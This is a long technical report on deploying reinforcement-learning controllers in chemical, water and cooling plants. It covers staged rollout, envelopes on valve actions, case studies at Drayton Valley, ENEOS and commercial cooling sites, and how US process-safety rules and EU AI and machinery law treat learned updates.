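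Chan and colleagues' reactor shows why testing on recorded data is not enough. Their Gaussian process explained 97.8% of the variation in recorded runs that it had not trained on, yet the reactor still ran away when the controller used the model's predictions without the uncertainty penalty. The engineers therefore also let version 8 control a simulator from the start of each upset, so that its earlier actions affect the conditions it faces later.

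**Running without control authority.** For two weeks, version 8 receives live measurements and calculates valve positions while version 7 keeps control. This exposes missing signals, late readings and calculations that take too long. The two-week trial has only about a 4% chance of including the yearly pump failure, which is why replay comes first. A policy that adds up past errors will keep accumulating errors it cannot correct during the trial, and may move the valves abruptly when it takes over, so the engineers reset that sum at the handover.

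**Limited authority.** Version 8 may now move the valve, but only within 5 points of version 7's choice. On a normal day, the reactor would settle no higher than 85 °C even if version 8 held the full 5-point difference. If warm cooling water had already brought the reactor to 86 °C, the same difference could trigger the alarm, so version 8 loses this permission above 83 °C. The engineers also log how often version 8 is at the 5-point limit. If it is there for half of every shift, the limit is blocking larger moves whose effects the trial doesn't show, and raising the limit requires a new test.

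The German heating policy had restrictions of this sort. It could only switch each unit off or run it at one of two settings, and it could only charge, idle or discharge the storage tank. It also had to keep each combined heat and power unit running for at least three hours. Even so, it never used the second combined heat and power unit and kept switching the storage between charging and discharging. It had done the same in simulation, so a reviewer who examined its behaviour as well as its scores could have questioned this before the real trial.

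**Rollback.** Version 7 stays loaded, and a single switch restores it. The engineers decide beforehand what triggers the switch, for instance one temperature alarm or ten corrections by the safety filter in an hour. On the heating network, the rule-based controller took over if a storage tank's temperature left a set range, and the learned policy resumed automatically once the temperature returned. On a reactor, that arrangement could pass control back and forth repeatedly, so a person should have to approve the return. Rollback doesn't undo changes to the plant. If version 8 has let unreacted material build up, version 7 has to run the plant with that material still in it, perhaps in a state its training didn't cover. If the catalyst has changed since version 7's release, an ordinary PID loop is the safer fallback.

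### Evidence for updating in service

A fixed policy gradually becomes a policy for a plant that no longer exists. Janjua and colleagues give the best direct evidence here of how quickly this can happen. Their drinking-water plant, the same one that Coblin and colleagues later studied, takes river water whose temperature and cloudiness change with the seasons and sometimes from one day to the next. It has 480 sensor channels, each read once a second. For a chosen sensor $o$, a neural network predicts a weighted sum of future readings,

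$$G_t=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\,o_{t+1+j}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this looks roughly 100 readings ahead.

The researchers trained the network on records and then compared a frozen copy with one that kept updating after every reading. Both copies received later records in their original order, as if the plant were running live. In a one-day test after training on four days of data, the frozen copy still predicted well. For a longer test, they trained on 1–23 November, used 24–30 November to choose the updating speed, and tested on 1–7 December, with one reading every 10 seconds. At the start of December, both copies' predictions of incoming water temperature and filter pressure were far from the correct values. Only the updating copy closed the gap, and it did so quickly. The paper shows this in plots but gives no error figures for the comparison.

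These were predictions, and no valve or pump acted on them. A bad prediction does no harm to the water, and the next readings correct it, but a bad action changes both the plant and the data that the controller learns from next. The design may also have made updating look better than it was. The researchers trained for 25,000 to 50,000 passes over the data and kept whichever network fitted its training data best, which favours memorising November over learning how the plant works. They also didn't test a frozen network retrained on the last week of November, which is what a plant with weekly releases would have used.

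Coblin and colleagues give a better idea of how long a fixed version might last. They trained a model on six months of records and tested different updating speeds on data that began one week, one month and three months later. With very slow updating, the model predicted filter pressure well after a one-week gap, but the slowest settings did worse as the gap grew. Here too, the model only made predictions from recorded data.

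The evidence for control itself is more limited. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a policy on historical bioprocess data, fine-tuned it online and got better results than behaviour cloning. But such policies often get worse before they improve, and the plant has to operate under them in the meantime.

### How often to release

A controller that keeps learning online can go wrong much faster than a fixed one. With a stuck thermometer, it can unlearn good control in four hours. A fixed policy becomes outdated as the plant changes, but fouling takes weeks to show, and the policy responds to 86 °C in March just as it did when it was reviewed, so engineers can watch the mismatch between the policy and the plant grow. For a reactor that can run away, the slower failure is usually preferable, provided that engineers release new policies often enough to keep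 up with changes in the plant.

A rough calculation shows what keeping pace might mean. Suppose each release costs $R$ in testing and review, and the daily loss from a stale policy grows by $s$ for every day since the last release. With $D$ days between releases, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{R}{D}+\frac{sD}{2}$$

which is lowest at $D=\sqrt{2R/s}$. If a release of the imaginary reactor's policy costs €2,000 and the loss grows by €5 a day, the best interval is 28 days. If the plant drifts four times as fast, it is 14. The formula counts only money, so if fouling could bring the reactor near its alarm within ten days, the engineers have to release sooner whatever it costs.

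River water can change faster than a plant can release new controllers. A plant in this position could keep its control rules fixed and update only the predictions that feed them. Janjua and colleagues suggest this arrangement, partly because operators can follow simple if-then rules. The controller's behaviour would still change between reviews, but the rules can limit what it does. For example, if a rule can raise a chemical dose by at most 10%, even a wildly wrong prediction can't make it raise the dose by more.

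Continued learning can also help engineers decide when to update a fixed controller. At the reactor, they could run a copy of the prediction model that keeps learning alongside the fixed one, with no connection to the valve. They would start work on a new release when the copy's error had been less than half the fixed model's for a week. However, the copy gets data only from the actions that the fixed policy takes. It can reveal that the cooler has fouled, but an engineer still has to schedule a step test to find out whether an unused valve position would now work better.

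## What operating plants have let learning controllers do

Janjua and colleagues only predicted sensor readings at their water plant. A student on the same University of Alberta water team had already let a controller act while it learned, in the town of Drayton Valley. The town now uses a related system on its drinking water, which makes this a rare public case of a learning controller moving from an experiment to a working plant. For each deployment in this section, the useful facts are what the controller could adjust, whether it explored or updated in service, who set its limits, and what anyone measured. Companies are usually open about what their controller adjusts and how much it saves, but much less open about how it learns.

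### A pilot plant that drained to the sewer

Drayton Valley takes its water from the North Saskatchewan River. The plant adds a coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together, and pushes the water through membranes that filter it. Engineers and researchers built a small copy of the plant inside the main one, with extra sensors, as University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* describes. The copy used the same river water, but all the water it treated went into the sewer while the team experimented, according to Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021). (Amii is the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.)

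In *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2022) let a controller learn from scratch how to set the coagulant dose. Every three seconds, the controller could raise or lower the dose by 0.5 mL/min or leave it unchanged, within a range of 0 to 10 mL/min. It chose at random 5% of the time throughout, so about 20 of the 400 decisions in a typical 20-minute production run were random.

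The score penalised coagulant use and water cloudier than the limit operators and engineers had given. The river was so clean that winter that the best dose was zero, and the controller found it in all five runs. This was an easy test, because a controller penalised only for using coagulant would have passed it too.

Liu then found two mistakes that a hazard study team would recognise. The score ignored free chlorine, the disinfectant left in the water, which regulations control strictly. Coagulant helps to remove organic matter that would otherwise use chlorine up, so a dose of zero was best only by an incomplete measure. The software was also writing to the wrong place. It changed the setting for the maximum permitted dose instead of the dose setpoint, and the pump worked out its dose from both:

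$$\text{dose}=10\times\frac{\text{setpoint}}{\text{maximum}}\ \text{mL a minute, up to }10$$

The pump delivers 2 mL a minute when the setpoint is 2 and the maximum is 10. Lowering the "maximum" to 4 raises the dose to 5 mL a minute. A limit offers little protection if the learning software can write to it, so a review needs a list of every setting the software can change, including any it isn't meant to change.

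A second controller used a better measure as its score, with organic carbon in the treated water in place of chlorine, but showed no improvement in 10 hours. A change of dose took about 30 minutes to affect the organic carbon and three hours to take full effect, so the controller made at least 600 more decisions before any result appeared. With one decision every three minutes, the score rose, but Liu warned that this single run may have been lucky or the river may have become cleaner.

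Liu argues that water plants suit reinforcement learning partly because their built-in safety layers block dangerous actions. That argument is reasonable for an overfull tank but less convincing for a chlorine shortage, or for excess coagulant that takes days to clog a membrane. The water went to the sewer, so no bad water reached the town even when the score was wrong and the software wrote to the wrong setting.

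### From the sewer to the town's supply

About 8,000 people use the main plant's water, so it has no such protection. By October 2023, a team at Amii had built a simulator from the main plant's data and was training controllers on it. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* that by June 2025, software from the Edmonton startup RL Core Technologies was adjusting the main plant's chemical doses and how often it washed its filters. Operators set the ranges for these adjustments, and the software runs on servers at the site.

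Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports possible cuts of 13% in chemical use and 15% in water wasted during backwashing, which cleans the membranes by pushing treated water back through them. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports the 13% as a cut in chemical costs already achieved, and a fall in the plant's average response time from 12 hours to one. Neither source gives figures for water quality, alarms or operator takeovers.

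Those missing figures matter because of how operators used to choose the dose. They tested different amounts of coagulant on samples of river water and picked the amount that left the clearest water. Liu explains that they then tended to add extra in case the river suddenly got dirtier. A controller that responds within an hour needs less of this extra coagulant than a crew that takes 12, so the 13% may be a real gain in efficiency. But part of it may be extra coagulant that the town would need on a day when the controller is wrong or switched off. Counting how often the treated water came close to its limits, before and after, would help settle this.

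A second controller adjusts the flow and duration of the cleaning pulses. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports that membranes near or past their ten-year rated life became 25% more permeable in ten months, compared with a parallel set. But a different agent, from the engineering firm ISL, ran the parallel set until September, so much of the comparison was between two automated systems. It provides little evidence of how the controller compares with manual operation.

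### Continuous learning as a product

In June 2026 the company, which now spells its name RLCore, launched RLTune, a product that learns continuously from live plants and sits on top of their existing controls. The software starts from a year or two of plant records, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, whereas Liu's controllers started from nothing.

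RL Core's *Safety Guardrails* lists a range for each setpoint, a cap on each change, limits on process variables, alarms and an off button. The first two are the clamps and rate limits described earlier, and operators manage their values. The company also lists "new setpoints tested by the RL agent" as a benefit, which suggests the software explores. RL Core has not disclosed how large or frequent these tests are, how often the policy updates, or whether anything checks a new policy before it acts.

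RLCore's founders stress that operators stay in charge. Chief executive Ganesh Rao told WaterWorld that "we don't think the world is ready for a completely autonomous AI algorithm". He gave the example of an operator who knows that a football game will raise the load on the system, which is information the software lacks.

RLCore co-founder Martha White said that the software learns from operators' actions during takeovers only indirectly, for instance through historical records. One advantage is that an operator's mistake is not copied straight into the policy. But if an operator takes over because the dose is too low and hands control back an hour later, the policy may choose the same dose again. Plant staff can still learn from takeovers if they log each one and an engineer decides whether to tighten a range. RLCore has not disclosed whether later updates use sensor readings from manual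 periods, which would allow takeovers to affect the policy.

### Cooling systems that explored and retrained daily

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) is the fullest public account of exploration in a working facility. It describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at a university campus and at a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the software chose 12 settings for the chiller plant, including which equipment to run.

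The software used a group of neural networks to predict energy use $E$ and 24 constrained quantities $c$. The spread $\sigma$ between the networks' predictions served as a measure of uncertainty around the mean $\mu$. From up to 100,000 candidate actions $a$, the software kept only those that passed a cautious test for each constraint:

$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

Of the actions that passed the constraint test, it usually chose the one with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, which penalizes uncertainty. With probability $\varepsilon$ it explored instead, drawing at random from the same actions with a preference for low $\mu_E-\alpha\sigma_E$, which favors uncertain ones. Each day the software retrained on all the data so far and produced a new policy.

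Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the controller's actions stayed within limits, but not that the building's response would, because they had to predict that response. They allowed small violations of the limits on the response and made manual adjustments where necessary. Trane's building management system ran its own safety checks, could alter an action before it reached the equipment, and could switch back to the ordinary controller.

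The software used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It also met the comfort constraints about as often as Trane's controller did, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). No other deployment covered here has such a comparison. It is useful evidence that a controller can explore and update daily without violating constraints more often, though a violation at these sites usually means that someone is too warm.

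### The distillation column at ENEOS

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, gave its controller more direct control over the plant but apparently less freedom to learn. At its Yokkaichi plant, operators used to adjust two valves on a butadiene distillation column about every 15 minutes, because neither PID nor advanced control could hold the liquid level while making the most of waste heat. The controller, from the automation company Yokogawa, now moves both valves itself.

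Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that engineers first trained the policy on a simulator. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the policy took control within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

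The AI controller ran for 35 days in early 2022 with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Some operators were therefore alarmed even though nobody took over, and operators who phone for permission may not feel free to use the off switch.

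The companies describe separate versions of the policy. A new one went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and staff later worked on another while keeping the current one as a fallback. The companies seem to have released fixed policies periodically, but neither says that the policy stays fixed between versions. Yokogawa (2023) states that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with the new version in April. A hazard study team would need to know which version was running at any given time.

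### Advice, fixed policies and small experiments

COMPAS, a software system publicised in 2026, is harder to classify. According to Evonik, its Oxeno business uses COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, and engineers trained the models on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. The software reads live data and recommends settings on a dashboard, but the operator decides whether to apply them. Evonik has not disclosed how or when the models change, so it is unclear whether they learn from the live data.

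At Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, Honeywell demonstrated a control platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) calls this a live proof of concept. A controller can operate autonomously with a fixed policy, and whether this platform learns in service is not disclosed.

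Imubit, which sells controllers to refineries, trains them offline in simulation. In the plant, they write setpoints within limits that plant engineers choose. The company says it has more than 70 live applications, far more than the number of controllers described here that learn in service. Imubit also corrects its controllers' estimates of product quality as laboratory results arrive, so the same policy can respond differently to the same raw readings.

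Controllers have had the most freedom where mistakes did little harm. *A TELUS AI agent approached sustainability like a chess game* (Woods, 2021) describes how the Canadian telecoms company TELUS let a controller teach itself to cool a room with one server and one cooling unit, within thermal guidelines. The hydraulic test bench of Maitan and colleagues and Liu's pilot plant fit the same pattern.

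In the table, "not disclosed" means that the accounts named above leave the point open.

| Deployment | What it could move | Explored or updated in service | Who set the limits | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drayton Valley pilot | Coagulant dose | Both | Research team | Score, dose, water quality |
| Drayton Valley main plant | Coagulant dose, filter washing | Vendor describes continuous learning; details not disclosed | Operators | Chemicals, wash water, membrane permeability |
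| Two commercial cooling sites | 12 chiller-plant settings | Both, with daily retraining | Not disclosed | Energy, comfort constraints |
| ENEOS column | Two valves | New versions; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed | Steam, level, product quality, takeovers |
| Evonik Oxeno | Nothing directly | Not disclosed | Operators decide each move | Steam, CO₂ |
| Borouge | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
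| Imubit | Setpoints | Policy trained offline; quality estimates corrected in service | Plant engineers | Not disclosed |

### Savings are not safety evidence

Most of the published measurements concern savings, and some come from better comparisons than others. At the cooling sites, the learning software and Trane's controller alternated daily, so both faced similar weather. RL Core's *The RL Tune Architecture* describes a weaker design, in which the plant's existing control runs for two weeks and AI control then runs up to week 26. Two weeks in February, for example, are a poor baseline for a river plant during the spring melt.

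The company's figures for scrubbers, which remove foul-smelling hydrogen sulfide from the air at wastewater plants, also vary. RL Core's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports a saving of roughly 25% at an unnamed plant, while RL Core's home page gives 47% for scrubber chemicals at the utility EPCOR. The figures may come from different sites or periods, or measure different things. The case study also reports that removal efficiency stayed above 90%, which is closer to evidence of safety than the savings figures are.

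A controller can even achieve a saving by reducing a safety margin. If the imaginary reactor's controller let the temperature settle at 85 °C instead of 80 °C, the coolant valve would sit at 45% instead of 50%. Coolant use would fall by about a tenth, but the margin to the alarm would halve. An operator looking only at the coolant bill could not tell this saving from one produced by better control.

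ENEOS cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. It also reports that the policy keeps the column level within 5% of its target, though staff would like 2%. This is relevant to safety because it describes how the plant behaves, but an average range gives little information about the year's worst deviation.

### What the record of incidents can show

None of these accounts reports a trip, an injury or an environmental release caused by a learning controller. The smaller problems they do report are Liu's wrong setting, the manual adjustments at the cooling sites and the nervous phone calls at Yokkaichi.

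The best record belongs to ENEOS, where Sakura reported more than four years of operation without model-related problems. If problems occur at random at a constant rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-rT}$. A clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

$$r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

For four years this is 0.75 a year, more than seven times the dangerous failure rate of about 0.1 a year that companies usually assume for an ordinary control loop. For the 35-day trial it is 31 takeovers a year. The four-year record also covers more than one version of the policy, and what counts as "model-related" is partly a matter of judgement. For example, if a bad sensor misled the policy, staff might blame the sensor rather than the policy.

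The lack of reported takeovers at the other plants is even weaker evidence, because nobody has to publish them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten plants each ran a learning controller for two years and operators had to take over once a month at each plant, or 240 times in all. If each takeover had a 1 in 100 chance of being publicly reported, there would be a 9% chance of hearing about none of them. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, that figure would be 79%. Most of the accounts come from vendors, customers or project partners, who have little reason to mention problems.

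A major accident would be much harder to conceal, so the absence of reports is evidence that such controllers do not often cause disasters. But 20 plant-years without a major accident would rule out only rates above 0.15 a year for each plant. Supporting the imaginary reactor's original figure of one hazardous event in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 plant-years without one.

The kind of plant a controller has run matters as much as how many years it has run. The controllers known to have learned in service ran chillers, coagulant pumps and small test rigs, where an hour of poor control seldom leads to an explosion. Their record is little guide to how such controllers would perform on a reactor that can run away. ENEOS staff hope to extend their controller to the polymerisation plant downstream of the column, and expect this to be difficult.

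## When a learned update counts as a change under safety rules

ENEOS put a new version of its control policy into service in April 2022. The published accounts include no details of any review beforehand. A US plant with large stocks of dangerous chemicals would have had to decide whether the law required it to review the new version as a change. If its controller learned online, the plant would face the same question after every update.

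The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, enforces the main rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). The rule covers processes based on what they contain, such as a listed chemical above a threshold quantity or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. It dates from 1992 and does not mention machine learning.

### What the US rule requires

An employer needs written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, the procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. Operators must learn about the change and train for it before the affected part of the plant starts up.

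The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". For example, a pump can be replaced without review by another of the specified type, but not by one with a different capacity.

A modification also needs a pre-startup safety review if it is significant enough to change the plant's process safety information, which includes the safe operating limits and the consequences of deviations. The review must take place before dangerous chemicals enter the process. That timing suits a plant restarting after construction work, but it is hard to apply to a controller that updates itself during operation, when the chemicals are already in the reactor.

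A team must update and revalidate the hazard study at least every five years so that it matches the current process. The employer must also certify every year that the operating procedures are current.

### Four changes to the reactor's controller

For the invented reactor, the easiest case is a wider action range. Suppose engineers lower the coolant valve's stop from 20% to 10% open. If the valve then closes to its stop during normal running, the reactor reaches its alarm in 6 minutes instead of 8 and its trip in 14 instead of 22, which leaves operators 8 minutes between the two instead of 14. The plant's documented consequences for that deviation are now wrong, so it needs both management of change and a pre-startup review.

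A temporary exploration trial counts as a change almost as clearly. A non-mandatory appendix to the rule lists "experimentation" among the causes of changes in process technology. It also warns that temporary changes have led to catastrophes, and recommends that employers set a time limit and restore the original conditions afterwards. If the controller learned during the trial, restoring those conditions requires reloading the old weights as well as switching off exploration.

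A new reward is harder to classify because its effects are delayed. When an engineer raises the price of coolant in the cost function, the weights and valve position don't change immediately, but weeks later the reactor may be running at 85 °C. The appendix counts changes in operating conditions "to improve yield or quality" as changes in technology, which comes close to describing the purpose of a new reward. The sensible time for the review is before learning starts, because once the temperature has moved there is no single change left to approve.

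The appendix includes "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, so a new weight file that an engineer installs needs review unless it is a replacement in kind. Whether it qualifies as one depends on the plant's design specification. If the specification names version 7, version 8 does not qualify. If it asks only for a controller that holds 80 °C, almost any competent policy qualifies, including one that opens the valve 5 points less at 90 °C. A plant could therefore avoid most reviews by writing a vague specification, but it should not write one for that purpose.

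The rule does not settle whether weights that the software changes by itself count as a program revision. An ordinary PID controller also updates its accumulated error every second, and engineers don't send those updates through management of change. But reviewers of a PID loop can work out in advance how the accumulated error will affect the valve, while nobody can work out how a large network will behave after training on next month's data. Whether reviewers can predict an update's effects seems a better test than whether a file has changed, especially as a network with a memory can adapt its behaviour while its weights stay fixed.

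### Every update, fixed releases or an envelope

If the reactor's controller updates once a minute, having people approve every update would take 240 hours of review a day, at ten minutes for each of the 1,440 updates. Nightly retraining is more manageable, but it would cost €730,000 a year at the €2,000 per release assumed earlier. Reviewers under that pressure would soon sign forms without reading them. If software runs the approval tests instead, people are approving the tests and the range of policies that would pass them.

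Approving only fixed releases requires the least interpretation of the safety rules, because each release is a change with a date, a technical basis and a person who authorised it. One release every 28 days costs about €26,000 a year, plus whatever the plant loses by running a slightly outdated policy.

With an envelope, the hazard study team approves a set of limits, and updates within them need no further approval. The appendix gives this some support, because it states that operators need flexibility to work within established parameters and requires management of change when they go outside them. If the design specification includes the envelope, an update inside it arguably satisfies the specification. The counterargument is that the appendix refers to pressures, temperatures and flows. An operator who chooses a different flow within the permitted range has not altered the equipment,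 whereas an update alters the controller that chooses the flow. Both readings are reasonable, and a plant could not be sure which one an inspector would take.

### An envelope for the reactor

An envelope relies on the claim that every policy inside it is safe, which limits on the valve can support but limits on a network's weights can't.

Suppose the reviewed version of the reactor's policy is $u_{\text{ref}}=50+2(T-80)$. It keeps running on a computer that the learning software cannot write to, and the valve accepts only positions within 4 points of its output:

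$$|u-u_{\text{ref}}(T)|\le 4$$

The 4 points cover learning and probing together. This is the limited authority of a release trial, made permanent. Now let warm cooling water arrive that would heat the reactor by 6 °C if the valve stayed at 50%, and let the learned policy be as bad as the envelope allows, always 4 points too far closed. With $r$ again the strength of the reactor's tendency to return to normal, the temperature settles at

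$$T=80+\frac{6+4}{r+2}$$

| Tendency to return, $r$ | Highest temperature |
|---|---|
| 1 (the value near 80 °C) | 83.3 °C |
| 0.5 | 84 °C |
| 0 | 85 °C |
| −1 | 90 °C, the alarm |

If the reactor starts below these temperatures, no sequence of policy updates or probing moves can push it above them. A hazard study team can check this on one page.

This result assumes a working thermometer, since $u_{\text{ref}}$ depends on the reading. If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the learned policy can hold the valve at 46%, and on the same warm day the reactor climbs towards 90 °C with $r=1$ or 100 °C with $r=0.5$. The envelope also has to be measured from the reviewed version. If each night's policy became the reference for the next, the valve could reach its 20% stop in eight nights, even with every update inside the limit.

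The limits below are illustrative.

| What the envelope bounds | Limit | What staff monitor | Response if exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve position | Within 4 points of the reviewed version | Time spent at the edge of the band | Engineering review above 5% in a week |
| Conditions for learning | 78 to 83 °C, trip in service, sensors in agreement | Temperature and trip status at each update | Learning and exploration stop |
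| Learning settings | Reward, step size and input scaling as reviewed | Daily comparison of the files | Reload the reviewed version; management of change |
| Effect of the valve | 0.8 to 1.2 °C per point near 80 °C | Monthly step test | Reload the reviewed version |
| Alarms with exploration as a cause | One a quarter | Alarm replays | Exploration stops until the team has met |

The values of $r$ at higher temperatures have to come from laboratory work on the reaction. Each envelope covers only one reactor. If four reactors on a shared cooling main all open their valves by the permitted 4 points at once, the main has to supply coolant for 16 points of extra valve travel, and none of the envelopes prevents this.

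The approach also makes the policy less flexible. If a new catalyst requires a policy 10 points away from the reviewed version, the learned policy will reach the edge of the band and go no further. The plant then needs a new release and a new review, which is probably appropriate after a catalyst change.

### Delta HAZOP and gradual drift

Even inside an envelope, small changes accumulate and interact with changes in the plant. The process industries already have a method for reviewing such creeping change, the IChemE Safety Centre's Delta HAZOP. The team compares the plant as it now runs with the assumptions in the last full study, rather than working through guidewords again. It uses the control system's stored data to find near misses, operators stepping in more often than expected, and extra demands on the safety system.

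Nearly all of that would reveal the effects of a learning controller. The team would also need to record the gap between the current policy and the reviewed version at a set of test temperatures, the number of probing moves, and the number of times the envelope corrected the valve. The guidance also rejects copying one unit's HAZOP to an "identical" unit, because installed equipment stops being identical once people operate it differently. Two reactors would diverge faster if their controllers learned separately.

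Delta HAZOP requires that the plant already have a high-quality HAZOP from its operating phase and have had no significant incident or near miss since. If exploration has nearly caused an accident, the plant therefore needs a complete new study. The IChemE Safety Centre also stresses that Delta HAZOP does not replace management of change, and leaves each site to confirm that local law accepts it for revalidation.

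The reactor's owners could hold such a review every six months, or sooner if the policy has used more than half of its 4-point band at any test temperature. They would still find drift only after it had happened, so the band has to keep the plant safe in the meantime.

### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to addressing learning controllers directly. The EU AI Act requires certain "high-risk" systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market or into service. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, Article 3(23) defines a modification as substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements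 or changes the system's intended purpose.

Article 43(4) has a separate provision for systems that keep learning. According to *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start. The provider can't know in advance exactly what a controller will learn from new data, so in practice it has to set limits on the changes, as in the envelope approach. CERRE also reads the provision as calling for limits, and adds that changes outside the assessed limits could bring new risks.

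It also gives providers a reason to ask for generous limits. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor who declared that the reactor's policy might choose any opening between 20% and 80% would have foreseen every possible update, but would then have to show that all of them comply, which they don't on this reactor.

If the company running the plant takes the system beyond its assessed limits, responsibility can pass to that company. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must arrange the new assessment, although under general EU product guidance it need not repeat tests on parts the change does not affect. An engineer might make such a modification without realizing it by widening a vendor's valve range in the settings menu.

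CERRE also describes a chain of medical systems in a hospital. One supplier recalibrates a risk score under an approved change plan, and the patient monitors that use the score then work outside the range their makers tested, even though none of the systems has had a substantial modification. The reactors on a shared cooling main have much the same problem.

### How far the AI Act reaches into chemical plants

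None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes them apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I. The amendments did not change the definition of substantial modification or the provision on continued learning.

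The infrastructure category in Annex III covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not chemical production. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines as a narrow gateway even for a water company, because the system must be intended for use as a safety component. A chemical plant is more likely to come under the Act through Annex I, which still includes the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. That route also requires the system to be a safety component of a regulated product, or a regulated product itself, and the product must need third-party assessment.

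Under the July amendments, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. The reactor's policy seems to be for optimisation, since it exists to save coolant. But if it failed with the valve at 20%, the reactor would overheat, which appears to meet the exception, though the plant could argue that the trip would act first. A policy that closes the valve to explore has not failed or malfunctioned, so the wording misses this case, as does a HAZOP row that lists only "controller failure".

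If a controller is already in service when the duties begin, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. An update within limits that the designers set from the start probably doesn't change the design, while a new network structure or a wider valve range probably does, but the amending regulation gives no example of a system that learns.

For most European chemical plants, the duty to review changes comes mainly from the Seveso III Directive on major accident hazards. The directive requires procedures for planning modifications but, like the US rule, does not define when a learned update counts as a modification.

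### "Self-evolving behaviour" in machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to carry out safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

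The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and whether the term covers a model that engineers trained and then froze is in dispute. On the narrow reading, which better fits the ordinary meaning of the words, a frozen model doesn't evolve, and the manufacturer's duty to assess hazards from the system's intended evolution makes sense only if something changes after sale. On the broad reading, the behaviour evolved during training. This reading better fits the reasons for wanting an independent check, since a frozen network is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. A manufacturer of a fixed, learned safety filter would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading without asking an assessment body first.

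Because the rules are limited to safety functions, they could be stricter for a safeguard in a process plant than for the controller that makes it necessary. A policy that runs a pump for efficiency does not perform a safety function, even if it updates every minute. A safety filter that restrains the policy may well perform one, and if it does and its model also learns, it falls under the strictest rules.

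It is also unclear how much of a plant counts as machinery. The European Union's definition requires linked parts, at least one of which moves, and a drive system. Pumps, compressors and stirrers qualify, as do assemblies of machines that work as a whole, but a reactor vessel with its pipework does not easily fit the definition. The regulation does not cover machinery for nuclear installations where complying could undermine nuclear safety.

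The definition of a substantial modification is also narrower here than in the AI Act. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also call for either new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A learned update that made a compressor run slightly closer to its limits would rarely meet that test.

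The 2026 amendments left the wording on self-evolving behaviour and the application date unchanged, but moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. In exchange, the European Union requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half before then, the existing wording will apply without those requirements.

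### Guidance from the security agencies

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. It covers AI that updates control logic as well as AI that only monitors or advises. The agencies want people to stay responsible for safety decisions. They also want operators to test AI away from the live plant and keep a way of running without it. For the reactor, that would mean having a tested way to switch back to an ordinary PID loop and a crew that still practises using it.

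The guidance is not binding. It gives a plant good reasons to be careful about letting software rewrite its own control rule, but it doesn't set a threshold at which an update needs a new hazard study.
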